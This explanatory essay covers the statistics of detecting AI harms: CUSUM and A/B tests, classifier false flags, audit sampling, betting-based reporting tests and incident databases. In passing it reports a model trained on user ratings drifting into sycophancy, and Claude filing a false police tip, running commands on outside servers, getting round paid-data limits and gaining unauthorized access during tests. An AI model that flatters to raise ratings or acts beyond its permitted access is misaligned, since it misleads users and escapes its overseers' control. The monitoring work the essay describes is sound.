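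In this kind of training, the model writes answers, a *reward signal* scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the most useful answer would contradict the user in a tenth of conversations. In those conversations, users approve of 50% of honest answers and 80% of flattering ones. In all others, they approve of 70% of either model's answers. Overall approval is then 68% for the honest model and 71% for the flattering one. If the flattering model replaced the honest one, a CUSUM set to detect falling approval would never raise an alert, and a larger A/B test would only make the company more certain that users prefer the flattering model.

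A poor user rating usually means that an answer went wrong, as long as the company doesn't train on ratings. Once it does, the model learns whatever raises them, including the flattery that users prefer, and a good rating becomes weaker evidence of a good answer. A measure that the company keeps out of training doesn't lose its value as a warning in this way.

Leaving out raw ratings may not be enough. Companies also train chatbots with *preference models*, which predict the answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that its developers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes chose the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's judgment.

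With a better outcome measure, an A/B test can detect quite rare harms. If a harm affects 0.07% of users each week and an update doubles that rate, a company has an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 34,000 users in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. But the company must be able to recognize the harm, and the harm must occur before the test ends. A two-week test would not reveal a dependence that takes months to develop. In its first statement about its update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

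### A month to fix a fault in 0.8% of requests

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the machinery that runs the models:

- From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic made this far more common, and the share reached 16% at its peak on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.
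- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally produced wildly unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- Also from 25 August, a hidden compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic reversed the change that exposed it on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another.

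Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The dilution formula from the Vioxx example explains much of the delay. If misrouted requests drew a thumbs-down three times as often as others, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the total number of thumbs-downs by only 1.6%, while misrouting 16% would raise it by 32%. If the daily thumbs-down rate normally had a standard deviation of 5% of its average, the early rise would be about a third of a standard deviation and the later one more than six.

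Dividing the data into groups can solve this problem. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and normally gets 1,000 thumbs-downs. If the 8,000 misrouted requests get 24 thumbs-downs instead of the usual 8, the total rises to 1,016. If the company watches only the total, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 54 days for an average run length of 1,000 days, even with no variation beyond chance. If it watches each group of servers separately, the delay is less than a day. With 1,000 such groups and the same overall rate of false alarms, the delay would still be only a little over a day.

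To compare user ratings across servers, a company has to record which server answered each request and link that record to the user's rating. Anthropic said it had no clear way to connect complaints posted online with recent changes to its infrastructure. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately suspect that day's change to traffic balancing.

Anthropic gave several other reasons for the delay. Its test questions were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

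The share of requests also understates how many people the routing fault reached. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their later requests were likely to go there too. On Google's cloud platform, the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and it restored it on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug, fixed on 10 April, that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in sessions idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it told the model to write shorter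 answers, and it withdrew the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

Anthropic again had trouble distinguishing early complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. It credited users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with identifying them. The first change was different because Anthropic had announced it and users objected soon afterwards. The company spent much of those 34 days trying to make the setting clearer before abandoning the change.

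The forgetting bug had passed both human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and its full context to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better code review may help more with faults like this than better statistics would.

### Twelve weeks for one false police tip

Some harms are single events, so there is no rate to monitor. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that during tests and internal work, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on outside servers, worked around restrictions on paid data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

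One of those forms went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

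Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable", though 81 days had passed between the tip and the notification.

User feedback could not have revealed the false police tip, because no customer was involved and the police had no reason to suspect an AI. But a test run like this one leaves a *transcript*, a complete record of what the model did, so Anthropic had the record but lacked a search that would find the tip. Since the expected number of false police tips is zero, one confirmed case is enough to act on.

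Before a disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling records for the independent evaluator METR.

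Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four known incidents again is only limited evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find, since earlier searches had already found them. Planting realistic examples among the transcripts would be a better test. If the company planted 59 examples and the search found them all, the company could be 95% confident that the search catches at least 95% of incidents like the planted ones.

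| Problem | How widespread | Began | Company's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Everyone who received the update | 24 April 2025 | First correction, 27 April | 3 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 5 August 2025 | Fix, 4 September | 30 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March 2026 | Fix, 10 April | 15 days |
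| False police tip | One form | 18 July 2026 | Police notified, 7 October | 81 days |
| Unauthorized access during a test | One incident | January 2026 | Discovery, August | About 7 months |

The delays were longer for rarer problems, as expected, but these are only a few cases that the companies chose to publish. The problems also differ in how easily people notice them. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them and that Claude had become forgetful.

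A widespread change that users like could last much longer. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs or replace users' judgment appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. They did not report this until January 2026. They don't know the cause, and the rise may partly reflect a change in which users give ratings. Counting complaints would not have revealed the trend, because users tend to rate such conversations well.

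### Counting harms in conversation logs

A company can measure harms that users don't report by running a *classifier*, software that labels each conversation, over its logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used this approach to estimate that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

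These numbers count people who may be vulnerable, most of whom ChatGPT may not have harmed. If the numbers rise, the model may be worsening people's distress, or more people in distress may be turning to it for help. OpenAI therefore also estimated how often the model answered such people badly. It found that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of inadequate answers in real use by 65% for both psychosis and self-harm. It cautioned that its prevalence estimates could change significantly as its methods improve.

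Sharma and colleagues looked for potential harm to users in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort the user's beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

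They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a delusion or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found the first kind of sign in 0.048% of conversations and the second in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because many people would never tell the chatbot about their regret. Most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them.

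Sampling error in these percentages is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080% for the 0.076% figure. Errors by the classifier could matter far more. Over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If there are five moderate cases for every severe one, and the classifier rates a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, the count of severe cases will be 50% too high. The first screening step lowers the count, because it discarded slightly more than 10% of the conversations that should have gone on to the second.

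A change in what people talk about can also look like a change in the model. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. If 5% of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points with no change in Claude's behavior. Calculating the rate separately for each topic avoids this mistake.

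Some harms don't appear in any single conversation. OpenAI has written that signs of risk can be spread across many messages, or hidden in otherwise ordinary ones, and become clear only over time. A classifier that checks each conversation separately will miss many of these signs.

### When most flags are false

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it does not flag. When a harm is rare, even a classifier with excellent specificity produces many false flags. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users, 700 are real cases, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999. Only 39% of its 1,629 flags are correct.

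OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false flags to catch a useful share of the real cases.

The greater problem for monitoring is that false flags hide changes in the real harm. If the number of real cases doubles, the classifier flags 1,260 of them and about 999 other users, so the total rises by only 39%. But if specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the total rises by 61% even though the number of real cases has not changed. A company that tracked the total would therefore react more strongly to the increase in classifier errors than to a doubling of the harm.

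Such a fall in specificity is quite plausible after an update. If the new model's answers about feelings are warmer, for example, a classifier that reads them may flag more harmless conversations. This can also happen in an A/B test, because only one group has the new model. If specificity stays the same in both groups, the false flags only increase the number of users needed in each group, from 34,000 to about 77,000.

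Counting users instead of messages raises the rate of false flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and the company counts anyone with at least one flagged message. If errors are independent, the classifier will wrongly flag 0.5% of people who send 50 harmless messages a week, seven times the share of users who OpenAI estimates show real signs of psychosis. A company can reduce these errors by requiring several flagged messages or by having a better model review each flagged user, but it will then miss some real cases.

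### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and explained how to correct it. If π is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share of people flagged is

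p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

The first term is the real cases that the classifier catches, and the second is its false flags. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.163%. Subtracting 0.1% for false flags leaves 0.063%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true prevalence, 0.07%. But if specificity has fallen to 99.8% and the company still uses 99.9%, the formula gives 0.18%, more than two and a half times the true prevalence.

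The company therefore needs an audit, in which people check the classifier's labels. The precision of the corrected estimate depends on the size of that audit as well as the number of conversations. The statistical software function *rogan_gladen_stderr_unk*, for example, requires the number of known cases and known non-cases in the audit. When the harm is rare and the logs are large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, and the 95% margin of error is roughly

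1.96 × √(Sp × (1 − Sp) / n) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where n is the number of non-cases that people have checked. With 1,000 of them, the margin is ±0.22 percentage points, three times the prevalence itself. To reduce it to ±0.035 points, half the prevalence, the company would have to check about 39,000 users chosen at random. Reviewers would find about 27 real cases among them, and could estimate the prevalence more precisely by counting those cases and ignoring the classifier.

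Checking a random sample of the *flagged* users is far cheaper. If reviewers confirm a share v of the flags, the formula simplifies to

π = p × v / Se

With 400 flags and a confirmed share of 39%, the margin is about ±0.009 points if the company knows the sensitivity. The company can also use the audit to tell a rise in harm from a fall in specificity, because a rise in harm increases the share of confirmed flags and a fall in specificity reduces it.

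| Situation | Flags per million users | Share confirmed | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1,629 | 39% | 0.07% |
| Real cases double | 2,259 | 56% | 0.14% |
| Specificity falls to 99.8% | 2,629 | 24% | 0.07% |

With 400 flags, the confirmed share has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the company could easily tell these situations apart. It could repeat the audit every week. When it changes the classifier, it should also run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while, or it won't know whether a change in the figures is real. OpenAI warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

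Reviewers also make mistakes. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether answers in mental-health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Errors matter less in an audit of flags, where a large share of the cases are real, than in a random sample. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of ordinary users in a random sample, they would report about 10,000 false cases per million users, against 700 real ones.

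An audit of flags cannot reveal the cases the classifier misses. In the example it misses 70 per million, or about one in every 14,000 unflagged users, so random checks would hardly ever find one. If the number of real cases doubled while sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, perhaps because users had started to describe their distress in new ways, the classifier would still flag 630 real cases. Neither the number of flags nor the share confirmed would change noticeably. To guard against this, a company could run a second classifier that flags far more conversations, and have people check a sample of those the first did not flag.

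All of these audits require someone to read private conversations, often with people in crisis. Sharma and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by having software write summaries that left out identifying details. But if the same model both labels and summarizes the conversations, its summaries may repeat its mistakes. Companies can more easily access conversations that users submit as feedback, but these are a poor substitute for a random sample, because people who don't realize a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain.

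## 2025 to 2026: Statistical alerts from user reports and public posts

People outside an AI company can't search its conversation logs, so they have to rely on what users report or post in public. Jessica Dai, of the University of California, Berkeley, has worked with several groups of colleagues on methods for turning these reports and posts into statistical alerts. They have tested one method on reports about vaccines and mortgages, and another on public posts about ChatGPT.

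### Groups that report more than their share

Suppose people over 65 make up 10% of a product's users but send in 20% of the reports about it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that raises an alert when there is strong evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users. Whoever runs the test chooses β and needs to know each group's share of the users, but not the total number of users.

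The group may be suffering more harm, or it may just complain more readily. Its overrepresentation is the product of the two:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number for all users. If relative reporting is at most b, and the left side is at least β, then

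relative risk ≥ β / b

In the researchers' example, b is 1.25, meaning that no group sends more than 25% more reports per harm than average. If the test shows that a group is overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75, its rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. But the reports alone can't show which value of b is right. If b were 2, the same evidence would establish only that the group's rate is at least 0.875 times the average, so the group might be no worse off than anyone else.

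Like disproportionality analysis in drug safety, the test would miss an update that doubled the harm to every group. With β = 2, a group that makes up half or more of the users can never trigger an alert, because its share of the reports can't exceed 100%.

The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and an AI company could compare versions of a model or sets of servers.

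Because reports arrive one at a time, the researchers run a separate sequential test for each group. They prefer a test based on betting, like those used to monitor machine-learning models. The stake grows when a report comes from the group and shrinks when it comes from anyone else. The researchers flag a group when its stake reaches 290 times its starting size, which keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of the 29 groups to 10%. For a single group, the threshold would be 10 times.

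Suppose β is 2 and a group with 10% of the users sends 40% of the reports. At full size, the bet multiplies the stake by 1.8 for each report from the group and by 0.8 for every other report. The stake then takes roughly 56 reports to reach 290, the threshold for 29 groups. The threshold would take about 23 reports to reach if this were the only group, and about 91 if there were 1,000 groups, which is only 35 more than with 29. Small groups delay detection more. A group with 1% of the users and 4% of the reports is just as overrepresented, but flagging it takes about 715 reports.

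### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the national vaccine reporting system, and replayed them in the order they had arrived. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. Government figures gave the shares of vaccinated people by age and by sex separately, so the researchers multiplied the two to estimate each group's share, such as that of men aged 18 to 29.

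To choose β, they used a second formula. Let t be the rate at which harmed people in a group send reports, and f the rate at which unharmed people in the group do, both divided by the average reporting rate for the whole population. Then

group's rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

The researchers assumed that f is at most 2 for any group. An alert at β = 2 then implies that at least some of the group's reports reflect real harm.

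They compared the betting test with two versions of a simpler test, the *Z-test*, which counts a group's reports and raises an alert when the count exceeds the permitted number by a margin. One version uses a margin wide enough to guarantee the 10% limit on false alarms. The other uses a narrower margin, which reliably keeps to that limit only when there are many reports. The table shows when each test would have raised an alert in 2021.

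| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 reports, 23 March | 80 reports, 5 April | 241 reports, 8 May |
| Z-test, guaranteed limit | 69 reports, 28 March | 111 reports, 20 April | 530 reports, 30 May |
| Z-test, approximate limit | 34 reports, 22 February | 70 reports, 30 March | 256 reports, 10 May |

The approximate test is the fastest to raise an alert for young men, after 34 reports, but its limit on false alarms is least reliable when there are so few reports. The researchers therefore required at least 25 reports before it could raise an alert. They also shuffled the reports 100 times to see how much the results depended on their order. By the hundredth report, the approximate test had flagged a group in all 100 shuffles, the betting test in about 80 and the guaranteed Z-test in about 20.

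The FDA authorized a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 on 10 May, two days after the betting test's alert for boys, so the alert must have been based mainly on reports about 16- and 17-year-olds. The FDA added a warning about myocarditis to the vaccines' fact sheets on 25 June, three months after the alert for young men.

As with changes to drug labels, that lead overstates the test's advantage, because the warning came at the end of an investigation. The researchers also knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that early case reports from doctors might have led someone at the time to choose it, which is plausible, but then the doctors would deserve much of the credit. The test would have been most useful for showing who was at risk. According to Dai and colleagues, the first database study of the problem did not separate patients by age and sex, and only later studies confirmed that young men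 were the worst affected.

A more serious weakness is that the test ignores how common myocarditis normally is. It compares young men's share of the reports with their share of vaccinated people, even though young men get myocarditis more often than most people without any vaccine. Dai and colleagues left out the background rate because it is tiny, at most about 2 cases per million doses. But if the vaccine had been harmless, those few cases would have been the only genuine ones to report, and young men could still have been overrepresented among them. To know whether the vaccine was to blame, a reviewer would have needed to compare the reports with background rates, as weekly vaccine surveillance does.

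### Mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues used mortgage data to test what happens when people report harms that did not occur. Journalists had found large racial disparities in US lending decisions from 2019, even between applicants with similar finances. The researchers took applications to three large lenders and counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant's debts were low for their income. They then simulated reports from rejected applicants, whom they divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

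They tried three reporting patterns. In the most favorable, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances sent a report, compared with 10% of those with the worst finances. In the least favorable, the percentages were reversed. In the third, every rejected applicant sent a report.

| Reporting pattern | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
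|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly real harms | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every rejection | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly false reports | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

These are averages for the betting test over 100 random orders, and the relative risk is for the first group it flagged. In one of the 100 runs behind the 16,425 figure, the test raised no alert within 40,000 reports. Bad reports produced faster alerts about slightly less harmed groups. When β was raised from 1.2 to 1.8, an alert took 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which they show does not increase the chance of a false alarm.

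The flagged groups were worse off, but the β/b formula could not have guaranteed it. Under the least favorable pattern, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. With b = 2.7 and β = 1.8, the formula guarantees only a relative risk of at least 0.67, which is not evidence of harm. The method probably did better than its guarantee because lenders who often rejected a group's weaker applicants also rejected many of its stronger ones. For another product, the groups that complain most might not be the most harmed.

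### Posts about ChatGPT as a therapist

Few AI companies have a public reporting system to which anyone could apply this test, but many users discuss chatbots online. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analyzed 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They also designed a monitoring method, PuLSE, that could have run while the posts were arriving:

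1. A *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that describes each post with a few recurring topics, learns 64 topics from the posts so far. A language model names them.
2. A sequential test checks whether these topics still describe new posts well. If the error has risen by more than 5%, PuLSE raises an alert and learns new topics from all the posts to date.
3. For each topic that someone has chosen to watch, another test checks whether its share of posts has risen by more than 5% from its past level.

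Both tests use the same kind of bet as the test for groups. The researchers set the chance of ever raising a false alert about any watched topic at 10%. PuLSE learned its first topics from the 16 weeks of posts up to March 2023, and learned new ones in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

The table shows when it would have raised an alert. The first date for each topic applies if only that topic was tested. The other dates are adjusted for testing 3 or 64 topics at once.

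| Topics learned | Topic | Alone | Among 3 | Among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT as a therapist | Never | Never | Never |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| September 2023 | Gratitude toward ChatGPT | 25 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| April 2024 | Relying on AI as a therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |

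The alerts depended most on how the topic was defined. The earliest model already had a therapy topic, but it never triggered an alert, probably because it did not match the way people later wrote about therapy. Testing 64 topics instead of one delayed the alert by eight weeks for the best-defined topic and by more than five months for the vaguer "medical and psychological advice", where evidence built up more slowly.

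According to the researchers' later analysis, posts about therapy began to increase on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The alert came five and a half months later, on 29 October 2024, and almost six months before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT's flattery notorious. A typical day had about 107 posts, of which only 1% to 3% were about therapy, so the method had just a few relevant posts a day.

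The alert probably would not have surprised OpenAI. The company's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had discussed users becoming emotionally reliant on the model, and a year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been tracking such use for "the past year or so". *The Washington Post* published an article on AI therapy four days before the alert. But PuLSE would have given a measured trend to outsiders, who had mostly personal stories.

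### Who would run a reporting system

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues propose dedicated reporting systems because Reddit was not designed to detect harm. Each system would cover a specific product, accept reports from anyone the product affects, combine them over time, and define in advance what pattern would lead to action. The researchers know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

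The last requirement exists because collecting complaints often changes little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must answer each one. Academics have found worrying patterns in the combined complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or legislation. By contrast, the authorities monitor VAERS for unusually high numbers of reports about a vaccine and investigate when they find them.

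The possible response depends on who runs the system:

| Who runs it | Example | Pattern that leads to action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Widespread dangerous behavior | Restore the previous model and review internal tests |
| A customer | A hospital, for software that writes up doctors' appointments | A type of error that could hurt patients | Warn clinicians and tell the developer |
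| An outside body | A nonprofit, for a bank's lending algorithm | One group suffers more harm than others | Gather evidence for a discrimination case |

A developer knows exactly when it released each update and can fix the product, but it can also define the system's scope too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body can publicize its findings or go to court, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that outsiders built to check Uber drivers' pay, no longer exists.

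People who run an outside project well may still not learn whether it made a difference. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the reported videos, especially among people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. A similar project on ride-share drivers' pay, FairFare, did lead to legislation.

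A customer such as a hospital may be the most promising place to start. It can stop using the product, it knows who its users are, and it has less reason than the developer to hide a problem.

### How far to trust such alerts

Dai and colleagues chose the therapy topic by hand in 2026, when they already knew it was important. Testing all 64 topics largely removes this advantage, and the alert would still have come in December 2024. But someone would then have had to recognize that the alert was important. Posts about hallucinations, lost conversations and slow responses also became much more common over the three years, and a rise of just over 5% is enough for an alert if it lasts. The researchers admit it is unclear whether anyone in 2024 would have considered the increase in gratitude important. A reviewer might reasonably have dismissed "relying on AI as a therapist" too.

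Reddit users are more likely than most people to be young, male, white and educated, so the forum is a bad guide to how many ChatGPT users rely on it for therapy. A trend in the posts can still be valid if this bias stays the same, because it then affects earlier and later posts equally. A change in who posts could distort the trend. The researchers found that the mix of new and returning posters was fairly stable, with about half of each day's posts coming from people who had not posted there before. They could not check whether the newcomers' ages or reasons for using ChatGPT had changed.

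Organized campaigns could easily trigger either method. If 1% of 107 daily posts are about some topic, one extra post a day doubles its share. In a new betting test with 29 groups and β = 2, eleven reports in a row from a group with 10% of the users would raise an alert. The 10% limit on false alarms covers only those that occur by chance, because the calculation assumes people report independently. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the danger and compare it to *review bombing*, in which crowds post hostile reviews to damage a product's rating. They suggest checking a sample of the reports and studying which incentives encourage honest ones. Drug-safety staff already read reports before acting on an alert. This would expose a crude campaign, but might not expose one in which an AI wrote the false reports to look different from each other.

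Missing reports are harder to deal with, because people who are pleased with a misleading answer, like some of the users Sharma and colleagues studied, will not report it. One partial solution is to accept reports from relatives, who may notice that a chatbot has convinced someone of something absurd. The mortgage experiment suggests another. An applicant can report a refusal without knowing whether it was unfair, and the unfairness appears only when someone combines the reports. This works when people can see the outcome, such as a refused loan, but does not help someone who never learns that a chatbot's advice was wrong.

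PuLSE avoids some of this problem because it counts what people write about, whether or not they are complaining. A user who praises ChatGPT as a better listener than any therapist adds as much to the count for the therapy topic as one who regrets relying on it. An alert may therefore not indicate harm. Of the posts about therapy that did not also mention companionship, a fifth were personal stories of ChatGPT's benefits, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

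Posts do not measure use very well either, because people write about what seems new or what moves them. The share of posts about programming fell from 5.0% in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025. The researchers attribute this to programming with ChatGPT becoming too ordinary to mention, or to people moving to more specialized forums. By contrast, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, by OpenAI's count. Yet when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the posts complaining about the change involved emotional attachment or support. These complaints suggest that the change mattered a great deal to those users, but they do not show whether GPT-4o had been good for them.

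Dai and colleagues do not say what OpenAI should have done with an alert in 2024. The company could sensibly have started by sampling conversations in which people used ChatGPT as a therapist and checking whether its answers had become worse since May. If they had not, it could have followed some of those users for several months to see how they fared. An outside group running PuLSE could have done neither, because only OpenAI had the conversations.

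## By 2026: Incident databases, reporting laws and missing usage figures

People without access to a company's conversations can collect reports of harm from the news, and lawmakers can require companies to report harms. Both approaches produce a count, but calculating a rate also requires usage figures, which only the developer has for most AI products.

### Counting news stories

The two main public collections select cases differently. Anyone can submit a harm or near-harm to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has automated this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then labels an event an incident if harm occurred, or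 a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

Both counts have risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. Totals for past years keep changing as editors add older cases.

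A 55% rise in reported incidents in a year is weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous. ChatGPT's weekly users alone grew by 60%, from 500 million in April 2025 to about 800 million less than a year later. If harm per user and the reporting rate had stayed the same, reported incidents involving ChatGPT would also have risen by about 60%.

The count also depends on where editors look. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with the 108 Atherton had reported for the three months to January. But after reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, editors had searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than 2 million people. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how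 often harm occurs.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is not a rate of harm either, because it would also fall if there were more stories about AI companies' profits. The list of hazards is also very broad. On 2 December 2026, for example, it gained an entry for Elon Musk's warnings that AI could lead to human extinction.

Surveys don't depend on news coverage. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that reported incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. But companies may overlook incidents or prefer not to mention them.

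### Six phases, with and without miles driven

Abraham and colleagues suggest borrowing from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials with unreliable case counts still had to decide what to do, so they classified outbreaks by phase. The researchers propose six phases for a type of AI harm:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody has looked.
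2. **Rare occurrence:** there are isolated incidents, few for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has stopped rising but remains high.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** controls keep incidents infrequent and minor.

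All but the first of these depend on a rate. A collision rate can be calculated for self-driving cars being tested in California, because the companies testing them must report their annual mileage as well as every collision.

In the four years for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures, the monthly number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles declined. They take this to mean that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but a decline of that size could easily occur by chance (p = 0.27).

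They then assigned each month to a phase twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using the mandatory collision reports. The two assignments matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The same method found five lasting shifts in the mandatory reports, but three of them did not show up in the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports.

The researchers conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they used news reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped. But their reasoning assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that mileage determines the number of incidents, and a safety monitor is meant to check that assumption. They also already had the official data, so a panel of experts without it might do worse.

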